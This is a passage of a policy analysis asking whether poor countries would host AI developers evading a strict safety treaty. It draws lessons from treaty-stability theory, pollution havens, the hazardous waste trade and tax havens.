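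Their last argument concerns votes and rhetoric. In climate talks, developing countries emphasized the claim that moving away from fossil fuels would slow their growth, and in disputes over drug patents they insisted that public health came first. Both claims influenced the rules. If governments come to believe that highly capable AI is essential to development, they may treat safety limits as another attempt by rich countries to hold them back. The national statements in Geneva in July 2026, which emphasized universal access, suggest that some governments are already receptive to this view.

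These are good reasons to include India and Brazil in any treaty, but they don't show that either would become a haven. The countries best able to host a large training run have big populations and a lot of trade to lose. Singapore, another of Abungu and colleagues' main examples, is a high-income country. A small, poor state would be better suited to hosting fine-tuning, because neither the host nor the developer has to spend much.

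### Competition from richer countries

Abungu and colleagues ask what developing countries could do, while Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold, two legal scholars and a computer scientist, focus in *AI regulation* (2025) on whom those countries would be competing against. The article treats rule-making as a game between governments and companies. A government decides whether to regulate, and companies then comply or look for a way around the rules. If they evade the rules, the government can tolerate it or extend its law to activity abroad, and a company that finds this too costly can leave the market. Companies can also play governments off against each other.

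Lancieri and colleagues cite the United States as a country inviting firms to escape stricter rules elsewhere. They read President Trump's January 2025 order withdrawing his predecessor's AI safety measures as a signal to companies that want a more permissive home. A poor country can't easily charge firms for lax rules when the United States offers them for free, along with better access to chips, capital and engineers. The poor country's lax rules become valuable only if the United States and other permissive rich countries adopt a ban.

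Lancieri and colleagues think a single worldwide set of rules is unlikely, at least in the short to medium term. They also doubt that companies will adopt European standards everywhere to avoid making several versions of a product. They expect "strategic fragmentation", in which big powers pursue separate policies on computing power, data and other matters while friendly countries cooperate selectively. Divided powers would find it harder to agree on a punishment for havens, so pS would be low. But if each bloc kept out AI systems built under rules it didn't trust, a developer in a haven would have fewer customers, so R would be low too.

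United Nations University's *The AI Governance Arbitrage* (2026) puts more weight on the risk that developers will move to lax jurisdictions and set off a race to the bottom. It cites no developer that has done so, and it proposes making auditable records of training and testing a condition of market access. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) argues instead that investment flows towards regulated markets because clear rules reduce uncertainty. That is plausible for a company selling medical software, but it has little bearing on a developer who wants to do something that every well-regulated market forbids. A strict treaty would create such developers, who would be customers for lax jurisdictions.

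### Treaties without a world enforcer

No court or police force can make a sovereign state join a treaty or obey one, so a treaty lasts only if its members prefer staying in to leaving. Barrett (1998), in *A Theory of International Cooperation*, worked out when they would. In the simplest form of his model, each country that cooperates gives a benefit g to every country, including itself, and bears a cost c. Since c is larger than g, each country would rather leave cooperation to the others.

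Take ten countries, with g = 3 and c = 4. If all cooperate, each receives 30, pays 4 and ends up with 26. A country that leaves still receives 27 from the other nine and pays nothing, so it gains by leaving. The nine could threaten to stop cooperating too, but they each still have 23, and carrying out the threat would leave them with nothing. The deserter knows they won't do it. The threat is believable only when the remaining countries would lose nothing by giving up, which limits full cooperation to groups of at most:

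> 1 + c/g countries

With g = 3 and c = 4, the treaty has two members. With g = 1 and c = 149, it has 150, but each gains only 1. Barrett concludes that a nearly worldwide treaty can hold together this way only when it achieves little more than countries would get without it.

Treaties with few members can still do some good. In a pollution example from Barrett's work, cited by the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization, ten countries earn 38,000 in total without a treaty and 200,000 if all cooperate. Only three will stay in a treaty, because a fourth would earn 5,600 by joining and 6,200 by staying out. The three-member treaty still raises the total to 57,200. A small treaty may work better for frontier AI, since an agreement among the few states that can build it would cover most of the danger. Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues suggest in *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* that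 a few powerful states might find safety worth providing whatever the others did, but they also warn that uncoordinated action could speed up the race.

A worldwide ban could still succeed despite Barrett's result, because his model assumes that all countries are identical and covers only benefits that no one can withhold. Nearly every state has now joined the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. By Barrett's account, the benefits of a ban were so large relative to its cost that industrial countries would have banned the chemicals even if no one else had. The difficulty was getting poorer countries to join and preventing production from moving to countries that hadn't signed. The treaty addressed this by paying poorer members and restricting trade with non-members. An AI treaty could have the same structure if the leading powers became frightened enough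 to restrain themselves. It could also withhold things that outsiders want, such as advanced chips, as some proposals suggest.

A treaty of this kind still has to pass Barrett's test that members would actually carry out the punishment. The threat is credible against a country of 400,000 people, because cutting it off would cost its trading partners almost nothing. Cutting off India would hurt exporters and consumers in every member state, so members would be tempted to forgive it. A treaty could therefore most credibly punish the small states for which hosting pays best, provided its members noticed what those states were hosting.

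## Polluting factories and imported waste

When rich countries began regulating industrial pollution strictly in the 1970s, many people feared that the dirtiest factories would move to poorer countries with weaker rules. Economists have studied this for decades and found that most firms moved much less than expected. But one industry that could move easily did so within months, and mothers living near the Mexican plants that took over the work had smaller babies. These results show how far firms will go to escape a rule, which nobody can yet observe for a strict AI treaty.

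The trade in hazardous waste shows how governments behave more than how firms do. In the 1980s brokers offered several poor states money to accept toxic waste, and those states later campaigned for a treaty to ban the trade.

### Two claims about pollution havens

The pollution haven effect is the claim that stricter rules in one country push some polluting production abroad. The pollution haven hypothesis is the stronger claim that weak rules decide where polluting industry ends up, so freer trade would concentrate the dirtiest factories in the countries with the weakest rules. Taylor (2004), in *Unbundling the Pollution Haven Hypothesis*, called the hypothesis one of the most hotly debated predictions in international economics.

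The pollution haven effect can be real even if the pollution haven hypothesis is false, because a rule can move some production without determining where most of it happens. Suppose a poor country can make steel for $600 a tonne, while mills in a rich country make it for $480 to $600 because they have better machines and cheaper capital. A new pollution rule then adds $30 a tonne to every rich-country mill's costs. Mills whose costs were already above $570 shut down, and the poor country makes their steel instead. The others stay open and may even keep exporting.

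*Globalization and the Environment*, a research review by Copeland, Shapiro and Taylor (2021), describes a 1994 model by Copeland and Taylor in which the hypothesis does hold. Two countries, North and South, have the same technology and differ only in that North has more skilled workers. North is therefore richer, and its people want cleaner air. Under free trade, the dirtiest industries settle in South, and world pollution rises because those industries now operate under weaker rules. South's government chooses those rules because they suit its own people, who are poor enough to prefer the income to cleaner air. Real countries differ in other ways too. Many dirty industries, for example, need a lot of capital, which rich countries have in abundance.

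The effect alone could undermine a treaty on frontier AI. If a rule pushes a tenth of steelmaking abroad, the pollution there is limited to that tenth's emissions, but a single AI developer in a haven could still cause a catastrophe.

### Why early studies found so little

Early studies mostly compared industries at a single point in time. If strict rules drive production abroad, the industries that spend the most on pollution control should face the most imports. Researchers often found no such pattern, and a few found that industries with high control costs were leading exporters. Some concluded that the costs were too small to matter. Others adopted the Porter hypothesis, that regulation makes firms more competitive by leading them to innovate.

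Levinson and Taylor (2008) argued in *Unmasking the Pollution Haven Effect* that the method was at fault, partly because industries differ in ways the data don't record. Canada has natural resources, which are dirty to process, and Mexico has cheap labour, which suits cleaner assembly work. The United States therefore imported dirty goods from a rich country and clean goods from a poorer one, and data from a single point in time made it look as though weak rules didn't matter.

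The other problem was that rules affect trade, and trade affects the measure of the rules. Economists usually measured strictness by an industry group's spending on pollution control as a share of its value added (its sales minus what it pays for materials). For example, a group might contain two equally large industries, a clean one that spends 2% and a dirty one that spends 10%, for an average of 6%. New rules raise these figures to 3% and 15%. If the dirty industry then closes and the country imports its products, the group's average falls to 3%. An economist relying on that average would see imports surge while the rules seemed to become half as strict.

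Politics can also make strict rules look harmless to trade. Copeland and colleagues note that governments may be lenient with industries that are struggling against imports, and may regulate thriving exporters because their emissions are growing.

Levinson and Taylor studied American trade with Canada and Mexico in about 130 manufacturing sectors from 1977 to 1986. They compared each sector with itself over time, which removes lasting differences such as Canada's forests and ores. They then looked for changes in pollution control costs that trade in the sector could not have caused. States set much of American environmental policy, and different sectors cluster in different states, so Levinson and Taylor predicted each sector's costs from incomes in the states where it was located in 1977 and from the pollution that other sectors produced there. Furniture imports, for example, are unlikely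 to change how much oil refineries in the same state pollute.

With that correction, tighter rules raised the average sector's yearly net imports by about $14 million from Mexico and $79 million from Canada. These increases were roughly a tenth of the growth in two-way trade over the period. A simpler method, which compared each sector with itself over time, gave $6 million and $53 million. The larger estimates are less certain because their method fails one standard statistical check, but both methods find an effect. Much of the production went to Canada, which is not generally considered a pollution haven.

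### What drew foreign investors to four developing countries

Eskeland and Harrison (2002), in *Moving to Greener Pastures*, used factory records from Côte d'Ivoire (1977–87), Morocco (1985–90), Venezuela (1983–88) and Mexico (1990) to see which industries foreign investors chose. If those investors were trying to avoid environmental rules, they should have favoured industries in which pollution control was expensive at home.

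Eskeland and Harrison found no consistent link between pollution-control costs and foreign investment. Investors tended to favour industries with high control costs in Côte d'Ivoire and to avoid them in Venezuela, but both results faded once the study allowed for lasting differences between industries. In all four countries, a large domestic market attracted investors most. Using actual pollution instead of control costs, Eskeland and Harrison found that investors somewhat favoured industries that pollute the air, but not those that pollute the water.

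The foreign plants were also probably cleaner than their local competitors. Eskeland and Harrison had no emissions data for individual plants, so they used energy consumption as a proxy in four industries where the two were correlated in American records. In the three countries with suitable data, foreign-owned plants used less energy per unit of output, and a larger share of it was electricity.

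This is partly because stricter rules can lead a company to invest at home. Suppose a steelmaker could buy a more expensive furnace that pollutes less and uses less fuel. The fuel savings alone may not justify the price, but a new pollution limit might make the purchase worthwhile. The company would then spend less on fuel and might produce more at home than before.

These results have large gaps. Eskeland and Harrison had to assume that French firms, the main investors in Côte d'Ivoire and Morocco, faced the same pattern of costs as American ones. The Mexican data left out many *maquiladoras*, plants that assemble imported parts for re-export to the United States, which are among the factories most likely to have moved to cut costs. Eskeland and Harrison also examined all American investment abroad from 1982 to 1993, but without knowing which countries received it. Doubling pollution costs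 from their average of 1.3% of value added would have shifted that investment towards dirty industries by half a percentage point at most, and this effect disappeared when they accounted for other influences.

### The dirtiest industries are often the hardest to move

Such averages combine factories that could move with factories that couldn't. In *Footloose and Pollution-Free* (2005), Ederington, Levinson and Minier separated them, using data on American trade in 382 industries between 1978 and 1992. They rated how hard each industry would be to move by its shipping costs, the cost of its plants and buildings, and how much its firms gain from being near one another. A cement maker can't go far from its customers, because cement is heavy and cheap. A company with an expensive plant loses most of that investment if it leaves.

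For the average industry, a 20% rise in pollution costs went with a less than 1% rise in net imports. In an industry that was easy to move on all three measures, the same rise in costs went with roughly 6% more net imports, about eight times the response in an industry that was hard to move. Of the three, the cost of plants made the most difference. Ederington and colleagues also found that the response was about five times the average in trade with countries outside the OECD (a group of mostly rich countries), which usually had weaker environmental rules.

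Contrary to expectation, the industries with the highest pollution costs were, if anything, less sensitive to further increases than other industries, apparently because they tend to have costly plants and heavy products. So the mild record on pollution havens is partly due to luck. Rich countries regulated oil refining, paper and metals most heavily, and those industries can't easily move. A strict rule on an activity that is both expensive to clean up and easy to move might have a very different result.

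### Car batteries, lead and birth weight in Mexico

Battery recycling is one such activity. Recyclers break up old car batteries and melt down the lead, which is valuable. Both the lead and the batteries are easy to transport. The process can release lead into the air, and lead harms unborn children and lowers children's intelligence.

In January 2009 the United States cut its limit on lead in the air from 1.5 to 0.15 micrograms per cubic metre, while Mexico's limit stayed at 1.5. Tanaka, Teshima and Verhoogen studied the effects on both sides of the border in *North-South Displacement Effects of Environmental Regulation* (2022).

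Lead levels fell by 44% near the American plants that the new limit affected, most of which recycled batteries. Exports of used batteries to Mexico were flat from 2005 to 2008, began climbing within months of the change, and had quadrupled by the end of 2014. By then, five of the fifteen American recycling plants had closed. The value added by Mexican battery recyclers grew by 243% between 2008 and 2013, while similar Mexican industries shrank by about 2%. In the five years before the change, the recyclers had grown more slowly than those industries.

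Tanaka and colleagues compared mothers living within two miles of a Mexican recycling plant with mothers living two to four miles away, before and after 2009. The two groups should have been similar in most ways apart from how much lead they breathed. The share of babies weighing under 2.5 kilograms rose by 2 percentage points near the plants, from 9.5%. All of that increase came from hospitals run by the Ministry of Health, which mostly serve poor women without social security. When Tanaka and colleagues compared women who gave birth in the same Ministry hospital in the same year, they found a rise of 4.8 points, from 12.8%. They found no clear effect in private hospitals.

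The evidence has gaps, since nobody regularly measured lead in the air outside Mexico City and the production figures for 2013 come from only 15 Mexican plants. But the timing of the exports, the growth of the plants and the birth weights all fit the same explanation, and it is hard to think of another that does.

A 2011 estimate put the cost of complying with the American limit at $9.6 million a year for 14 plants, an average of less than $700,000 each, though older plants would have paid more. Even a modest cost like this may be enough to make an industry leave if it can move easily.

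Mexico also became a haven without its government doing anything. The government didn't advertise lax rules or charge a fee, and its lead limit stayed the same. In 2014, after several critical reports on the industry, it proposed tighter rules for recyclers, which took effect in January 2015, six years after the American change. A country could become an AI haven in the same way, by leaving its laws unchanged while others tighten theirs.

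### The reviews, up to 2026

Copeland and colleagues (2021) conclude that recent research supports the pollution haven effect, although its size varies a lot. In one study they cite, tighter Canadian air-quality rules cut the export revenue of the average firm that kept exporting by about 20%. Research on the European Union's carbon market has found little or no effect on trade, but most of it covers years when permits to pollute were cheap. Copeland and colleagues see little evidence for the stronger pollution haven hypothesis.

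By their figures, producing the goods that rich countries imported in 1995 emitted about half a billion tonnes more carbon dioxide than producing the goods they exported. By 2008 the gap was about 1.5 billion tonnes, or 5.5% of the world's emissions. But between 1995 and 2009, emissions in developing countries grew by about six times as much as this gap did, and most of that growth came from the countries' own development.

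South Asia's trade with the OECD should be a promising place to find pollution havens, because the gap in rules is wide and trade is heavy. *Concerns About Green Regulation Pushing Industry to Pollution Havens May Be Overstated* (2026), a ProMarket article by Irfan Saleem and Giray Gozgor, reports that some of South Asia's dirty exports did grow. Within individual industries, however, the link to environmental rules was weak, and rising demand and better production methods explained at least as much. *Revisiting the Pollution Haven Hypothesis* (2026) goes further, using a theoretical model to argue that stricter rules in poor countries can attract cleaner foreign investors. That may hold for a multinational with advanced equipment, but a company moving only to avoid the rules would have no interest in a country with stricter ones.

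### Waste brokers and African governments

In the waste trade, brokers paid people in the host country to accept the harmful material itself. By common estimates, disposing of a tonne of hazardous waste in a rich country cost $100 to $2,000 in the late 1980s, while brokers could dispose of it in Africa for $2.50 to $50.

Some exporters shipped waste to developing countries without asking the government. In 1987 and 1988 an Italian businessman shipped thousands of drums of toxic waste to Koko, a small port in Nigeria, and paid a local man about $100 a month to store them in his yard. Nigeria recalled its ambassador from Rome, seized an Italian ship and made Italy take the drums back. Around the same time, the crew of the *Khian Sea* unloaded about 4,000 tons of ash from Philadelphia's incinerators on a beach in Haiti, under a permit for fertilizer, and later dumped the remaining 10,000 tons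 at sea.

Brokers offered Guinea-Bissau about $600 million over five years to take 15 million tons of waste. That was $120 million a year, when the country's entire national income was about $150 million. In the earlier formula for the gain from hosting, R would have been about 80% of national income, far more than any plausible AI haven could expect. The government dropped the plan in 1988 after an outcry at home and abroad.

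It's unclear how much of the money would have arrived, and other governments considered such deals. But one of the world's poorest states turned down the largest offer on record. That year, the Organisation of African Unity, which included nearly all the continent's governments, declared dumping waste "a crime against Africa and the African people".

### The Basel and Bamako conventions

The Basel Convention, adopted in 1989 and in force since 1992, regulates the movement and disposal of hazardous waste. An exporting country must tell the importing country what a shipment contains and wait for its written consent. If a shipment turns out to be illegal, the exporting country generally has to take it back. Members may not trade hazardous waste with non-members unless they have a separate agreement.

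Many African governments thought the Basel Convention's consent rule was too weak. Such a rule protects a country only if the official who consents is acting in its interest, and a shipment that one government refuses may go to a neighbour instead. In 1991 African states adopted their own treaty, the Bamako Convention, which bans all imports of hazardous waste into Africa, including radioactive waste, and requires members to treat such imports as crimes. Developing countries also pressed for a ban within the Basel system, and in 1995 its members adopted an amendment that forbids rich countries from sending hazardous waste to poorer ones, whether for dumping or recycling.

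These governments were asking for a rule that would take away their own freedom to sell. The request makes sense if each government was worried about what its neighbours or its own future ministers would do. It also contradicts the simplest version of the fear about AI safety rules, which assumes that poor states want as much freedom as possible to undercut others.

Enforcement was slow and uneven. The Bamako Convention took effect in 1998, but its members did not hold their first conference until 2013, and only about half of Africa's states have joined. The Basel ban needed 24 years to get enough ratifications and took effect in December 2019. It binds only the countries that have accepted it, and the United States, Canada, Japan and Australia have not. The EU wrote the ban into its own law in the 1990s.

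That law did not protect Abidjan, the largest city in Côte d'Ivoire, although the country belonged to both conventions. In 2006 a firm in Amsterdam offered to treat a shipload of oily chemical waste from the trading company Trafigura for about half a million euros. The ship left with the waste, and a newly licensed company in Abidjan took it for roughly $20,000 and dumped it around the city. More than 100,000 people sought medical help, and the authorities attributed at least 15 deaths to the waste. Trafigura denied that the waste could have caused deaths or serious illness. It settled with the Ivorian government for about $200 million, and a Dutch court fined it €1 million for the illegal export.

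The battery trade shows a different weakness, because it was legal. The United States has never ratified the Basel Convention, but an agreement with Mexico allows the trade. Mexico's consent did not protect the women who lived near the plants. The convention still limited the United States to some extent. Tanaka and colleagues point out that the 188 countries that had ratified it were in principle barred from trading hazardous waste with Americans without a special agreement. Only Canada and Mexico had one, so American recyclers had almost nowhere else to send their batteries. An AI treaty could likewise restrict a powerful country that stayed outside it, if enough of that country's partners joined.

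### China's import ban and the countries that followed

Some countries import waste because they can use it. Liu, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) contrast the pollution haven view of the waste trade with what they call resource hunting, in which a developing economy that lacks raw materials buys other countries' scrap because it is cheap. Both explanations can apply to the same container, for example when a mill uses the paper in it and someone burns the dirty plastic behind the factory.

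China was the largest buyer of imported scrap, which it used to supply its factories. In 2017 it announced that it would stop taking 24 kinds of waste, including household plastic and unsorted paper, and its imports of plastic waste fell by about 99% in 2018. It banned all imports of solid waste from January 2021. China, a developing country, had decided that cheap materials were no longer worth the pollution, and it enforced the bans at its ports.

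Exporters sent the waste to other countries instead, as the theory of tax competition would predict. Malaysia's imports of plastic waste more than doubled between 2016 and 2018, and imports also surged in Thailand and Vietnam. These countries could now earn more from lax rules, because their biggest competitor had just left the market. Some local companies did so, often without licences. But within a year or so all three governments were restricting permits, and Malaysia began sending containers back. The Philippines returned 69 containers of rubbish to Canada in 2019, after recalling its ambassador.

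Firm bans came much later. Thailand prohibited imports of plastic waste from January 2025, and Indonesia announced that it would stop them the same year. From July 2025 Malaysia refused plastic waste from countries outside the Basel Convention, mainly the United States. In February 2026 it banned all imports of electronic waste, while anti-corruption officers were investigating officials who oversaw the trade. Importers had meanwhile brought waste in by mislabelling it. China's ban probably worked better because a total ban is easier to check at a port than a rule about how clean the plastic is, and because China had a customs service able to enforce it.

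Exporting countries have been tightening their rules too. A 2024 EU regulation bans exports of plastic waste to countries outside the OECD from November 2026, initially for two and a half years.

### Which of these conditions hold for AI

Whether AI developers would move depends on what they are doing. A company with its own data centre for training frontier models would find it hard to move, much like a refinery, because the plant costs billions and needs an enormous power supply. Ederington and colleagues found that high plant costs were the strongest factor keeping industries from moving abroad. But a developer can also rent computing power abroad, which leaves it with no plant to abandon. Fine-tuning public models and releasing weights need so little equipment that they are easier to move than battery recycling. ProMarket counts technology firms among the businesses most able to move.

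The cost of compliance would depend on the kind of rule. If a government required $20 million of safety testing for a $1 billion training run, the bill would rise by 2%, and cost increases of that size led few factories to move. The pollution research is therefore fairly reassuring about rules like the ones now in force. But under a ban, a developer that stayed at home would lose everything the project would have earned. The closer parallels to a ban are hazardous waste in the 1980s, when disposal at home could cost hundreds of times as much as dumping abroad, and the tenfold cut in the American lead limit.

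The harm from waste was local and visible. Residents of Koko could point to leaking drums, and Mexican researchers and journalists could visit a smelter. That gave people in the host country a reason to pressure their own government, even if it took years to respond. People who live near a data centre could not see or smell a dangerous AI model. They would be more likely to complain about electricity prices and water than about what the computers were training, so a government that hosted a forbidden project might face little opposition at home.

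A country that turned away a waste ship also fully protected its own people from that cargo, wherever the ship went next. Turning away a reckless AI developer prevents almost nothing if another country says yes. Developing countries would therefore have less reason to refuse on their own than they had with waste, and more reason to want a rule that bound everyone. Rich countries would also have a much stronger motive to police havens, because an AI system trained in one would endanger them too. They had little to lose when their waste went to Africa, which may be why they took so long to accept a ban.

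The Basel ban put the main duty on the countries that exported the waste. An AI treaty could likewise require the home countries of developers and chip makers to stop their companies from joining forbidden projects abroad. There are far fewer of these countries than countries that could host such projects. But they would have to impose penalties large enough to deter companies. The Dutch fine in the Abidjan case was only about twice what it would have cost to treat the waste in Amsterdam.

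## Tax havens

A company can avoid a tax by changing which of its subsidiaries reports the profit, without moving any of its operations. Avoiding a pollution rule requires it to move a factory, or at least a truckload of old batteries. The state that hosts the subsidiary provides its laws and very little else, as an AI haven would if it offered registrations and legal addresses but had no data centres. In October 2021, 136 of the 140 governments in a worldwide tax forum endorsed a minimum tax on large companies. The four that declined, in a rare case of open refusal, were all developing countries.

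### How profit moves while production stays

Suppose a drinks company sells $100 million a year in a country that taxes profits at 30%. Its local subsidiary spends $80 million on ingredients, wages and transport, makes $20 million in profit and owes $6 million in tax. The parent company then transfers the brand name to a subsidiary in a country that taxes profits at 5%, which charges the local subsidiary $15 million a year to use the name. Local profit falls to $5 million and local tax to $1.5 million, while the haven collects $750,000 on the royalty. The group saves $3.75 million a year in tax without changing its workforce or its products.

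A group can also lend money to its own subsidiary from a haven, so that interest payments absorb the local profit, or overcharge the subsidiary for supplies. Tax authorities try to stop this with the arm's-length principle, which requires subsidiaries to charge each other what unrelated companies would pay. An auditor can look up the market price of sugar, but not of the right to use that particular brand, because nobody else sells it. Some developing countries use a blunter tool, the withholding tax, which takes a share of each royalty or interest payment as it leaves the country. A 15% withholding tax would recover $2.25 million in the example.

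The haven gains $1 for every $6 that the other country loses. This still benefits a small state with few companies of its own to tax, as Kanbur and Keen's model predicts. Tørsløv, Wier and Zucman (2022) found in *The Missing Profits of Nations* that havens collect more corporate tax as a share of national income than countries with higher rates.

### Who gains and who loses

Tørsløv and colleagues estimated the scale of profit shifting by comparing profits with wages. Local companies typically make 30 to 40 cents of profit for each dollar they pay in wages, but foreign-owned companies in Ireland reported about $8. Differences in machinery, industry or research spending could explain only a small part of the gap, so the researchers treated most of the excess as profit earned elsewhere. By this method, multinationals shifted $616 billion in 2015, or 36% of the profits they made outside their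 home countries. As a check, the researchers added up the unusually large royalties, fees and interest payments flowing into havens and got nearly the same total.

The latest update, *Global profit shifting, 1975–2023* by Gidron, Wier and Zucman, estimates that multinationals shifted $1,038 billion to tax havens in 2023, or 34% of their foreign profits. Governments lost about $267 billion in tax, equal to 7.6% of the corporate tax they collected. The share of foreign profits shifted has fallen slightly since its peak just before 2018, when the United States cut its corporate tax rate and began taxing some of its companies' low-taxed foreign income. American companies account for the whole decline. Among companies from other countries, the share rose from 27% in 2018 to 31% in 2023.

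Rich countries lose the largest share of their corporate tax revenue to profit shifting. In 2023 Germany lost about 34% and Britain 23%, compared with 10% for Brazil, 9% for South Africa and 4% for both India and Nigeria. These percentages understate how much the losses matter to poorer governments, because African countries get nearly a fifth of their tax revenue from companies, about twice the share in rich countries. Gidron and colleagues give no separate figures for Kenya, Pakistan or Sri Lanka.

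Most of the gains from profit shifting go to rich countries. Ireland, the Netherlands, Switzerland, Luxembourg, Belgium and Malta received 57% of the shifted profits in 2023, and Singapore and Hong Kong another 22%. A few developing countries, such as Belize, Samoa and Vanuatu, are also havens, but their share is small. In taxation, poor countries are harmed by other states' lax rules much more often than they profit from lax rules of their own.

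### Why so few poor countries become havens

Tax havens' economies grew by 3.3% a year per person between 1982 and 1999, compared with 1.4% for the world, so selling low taxes looks like an obvious business for a poor country. Yet only about 40 countries and territories had become havens. To find out what set them apart, Dharmapala and Hines (2009), in *Which countries become tax havens?*, matched a standard list of havens with 2004 data on 209 countries and territories, 33 of them havens. Their governance score averaged measures of accountability, political stability, government effectiveness, the rule of law and control of corruption. The world average was 0, and most countries fell between −1 and 1.

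The average tax haven had 1.1 million people, compared with 33 million for other countries, and about twice the income per person. It scored 0.73 on governance, compared with −0.13 elsewhere. Rich countries tend to be better governed, so Dharmapala and Hines estimated how likely a country was to be a haven based on its governance, income, population and location together. For a typical country with fewer than a million people, improving governance from Brazil's level to Portugal's raised the likelihood from 26% to 61%. Income made no clear difference once they accounted for governance. Bad governance, rather than poverty, therefore seems to keep countries from becoming tax havens.

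The estimate for small countries rests on only 56 places and is borderline statistically significant, though the pattern is firmer in the full sample. Dharmapala and Hines also left out Liberia, a haven wrecked by civil war. Haven income might pay for better government, which would reverse the explanation. An earlier version of the study, *Which Countries Become Tax Havens?* (2006), tested this by predicting governance from the historical origin of each country's legal system, which recent haven income can't have changed, and found at least as strong a link. A later master's thesis by Flystveit and Oyna measured financial secrecy instead of using a yes-or-no list of havens, and found no clear link with governance. But secrecy attracts people hiding money, whereas most companies in the profit-shifting figures use legal arrangements.

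Trust in the haven's courts explains the link well. The drinks company has put its brand in the haven, where a government could seize it, raise the tax or let a well-connected local businessman claim to own it. If the brand is worth $150 million, a 2.5% yearly chance of losing it costs $3.75 million a year on average, exactly what the company saves in tax. A corrupt government can offer a rate of zero and still attract nobody, because companies don't believe it will keep the promise. Data on American companies' investments in 55 countries fit this. In the better-governed half, a tax rate one percentage point higher was associated with about 6% less investment, while tax rates made no detectable difference in the other half.

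An AI developer that built a data centre abroad would have even more reason to care about courts, since it could not move the building if a new government came to power. The poorest and worst-governed states would therefore struggle to attract large developers with lax rules. They could still attract people with little to lose there. Someone who needs a company name for a month, to release a dangerous model and disappear, may not care whether the judges are honest. Dharmapala and Hines cite research finding that badly governed countries are no less likely than well-governed ones to appear on lists of money-laundering centres.

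### A minimum tax that doesn't need the haven's consent

The 2021 agreement came out of the Inclusive Framework, a forum run by the OECD. Under Pillar Two, one of its two parts, multinational groups with yearly revenue of at least €750 million should pay at least 15% tax on their profits in every country. If the drinks company belongs to such a group, the haven's 5% tax on $15 million falls $1.5 million short, and the parent company's home country can collect the difference.

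| | No shifting | Royalty paid to the haven | Royalty, with the minimum tax |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tax in the country of sale | $6 million | $1.5 million | $1.5 million |
| Tax in the haven | $0 | $0.75 million | $0.75 million |
| Top-up tax in the parent's country | $0 | $0 | $1.5 million |
| Total | $6 million | $2.25 million | $3.75 million |

If the parent's country does nothing, other countries where the group operates may collect the top-up instead. The haven can keep the money itself by raising its own tax on large groups to 15%. Once enough big countries apply the rules, a haven gains nothing by refusing to join, because other countries collect the tax it gives up. This helps explain why Bermuda, the Cayman Islands and the British Virgin Islands all endorsed the plan. Bermuda, which had no corporate income tax, has charged large groups 15% since 2025.

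An AI treaty that put the duty on developers' home countries, as the Basel ban does with waste exporters, could copy the backstop in the global minimum tax and let any country where the developer sells impose the penalty if the home country does not. But a penalty for a dangerous AI project might not work if it came years late, whereas a top-up tax still would.

### Why four countries said no

Much of the refusal concerned Pillar One, the other half of the deal. It would have let the countries where a company's customers live tax a quarter of the company's profit above a 10% margin, if its global revenue exceeded €20 billion. In return, governments would have given up their own taxes on foreign digital companies.

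In January 2021, Kenya began charging foreign digital companies 1.5% of their Kenyan sales. Mersie's *Kenya spurns global tax deal saying numbers need interrogation* reports that a Kenyan tax official told the conference that 89 companies were paying by October, but only 11 companies operating in Kenya were large and profitable enough to fall under Pillar One. Replacing the tax with Pillar One could reduce Kenya's revenue even from one of those 11. If a digital company had €50 billion in revenue, €10 billion in profit and 0.2% of its sales in Kenya, Pillar One would let Kenya tax €2.5 million of its profit, which would raise €750,000 at a 30% rate. Kenya's existing tax would raise €1.5 million. The OECD replied that Kenya and other African countries stood to gain tens of millions of dollars.

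Nigeria made a similar calculation. Ahmed (2021), then finance minister, said in *Statement by Mrs. (Dr.) Zainab Shamsuna Ahmed* that the deal covered only about 100 companies and that fewer than half of them mattered to Nigeria. She expected Nigeria to give up more in tax than it would gain. She also objected to binding settlement of tax disputes, which Kenya opposed too, because Nigeria's constitution reserves those disputes for its own Federal High Court. Nigeria had a recent reason to distrust foreign arbitrators, because a London tribunal had ordered it to pay a gas company billions of dollars. An English judge later threw out the award because the company had obtained it by fraud.

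Pakistan endorsed a first version of the OECD tax deal in July 2021 but declined the October text. An official paper, quoted in The News International's *Biggest corporate sector tax deal by OECD*, complained that the deal would cover few companies and that Pakistan would lose its own taxes. Pillar Two offered Pakistan little because its withholding taxes of 10% to 20% on royalties and interest were already above the 9% minimum for such payments. The paper also argued that Pakistan, as a large market, would be in "a decent bargaining position" if it kept its options open. The OECD estimated that joining would bring Pakistan up to $150 million a year, according to The News International's *Pakistan to get Rs26 bn extra tax annually, says OECD*.

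Sri Lanka refused to join the OECD's global tax pact in order to protect its tax concessions, as people who fear defection would predict. It was offering tax holidays of up to 40 years in Colombo Port City, a business district. The Treasury's top official, Sajith Attygalle, told Fernando of Sri Lanka's Daily Mirror that a minimum tax would prevent such concessions. "As a developing nation, we need some space," he said. The head of the tax service claimed in The Sunday Times' *OECD's global tax pact* that many other countries had the same worry but kept quiet.

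### What the four did next

Kenya and Nigeria were among the 138 governments that endorsed a follow-up statement on the package in July 2023, while Pakistan and Sri Lanka again stayed out. Nigeria was still defending its refusal in May 2022, according to Ukpe (2022), in *FIRS says OECD minimum corporate tax agreement not in Nigeria's best interest*. Templars' *Tax Digest* (2023) reports that the OECD sent a team to explain the benefits to Nigerian tax officials in April 2023.

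Both countries have since written a 15% minimum tax on large multinationals into their own law, Kenya in December 2024 and Nigeria in a tax act that took effect in January 2026. Kenya also replaced its digital tax with one worth 3% of foreign companies' sales, twice the old rate. They had refused the deal because they thought it would make them tax foreign companies less, not because they wanted to be havens.

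In 2025 Pakistan imposed a 5% tax on foreign digital companies' sales. A business council of the US Chamber of Commerce called the tax discriminatory, and Pakistan's revenue authority suspended it from 1 July, the start of the tax year, according to ITIF's *Pakistan's Digital Tax Policy* (2025). American pressure therefore stopped Pakistan from raising taxes on foreign companies, not from undercutting other countries' taxes.

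Sri Lanka ran out of foreign currency and defaulted on its debts in 2022, which left it dependent on the International Monetary Fund (IMF). The Daily Mirror reported that IMF staff criticized the Port City concessions as out of line with the minimum tax. Under its loan programme, the government agreed to limit how long tax breaks could last and to report new ones to the IMF every month (News First, *Sri Lanka to Reform Tax Exemptions*, 2025). It also became the 172nd member of the main forum for sharing tax information. In November 2025 it published a bill that restricts Port City's exemptions (KPMG, *A Bill to Amend the Colombo Port City Economic Commission Act*, 2025).

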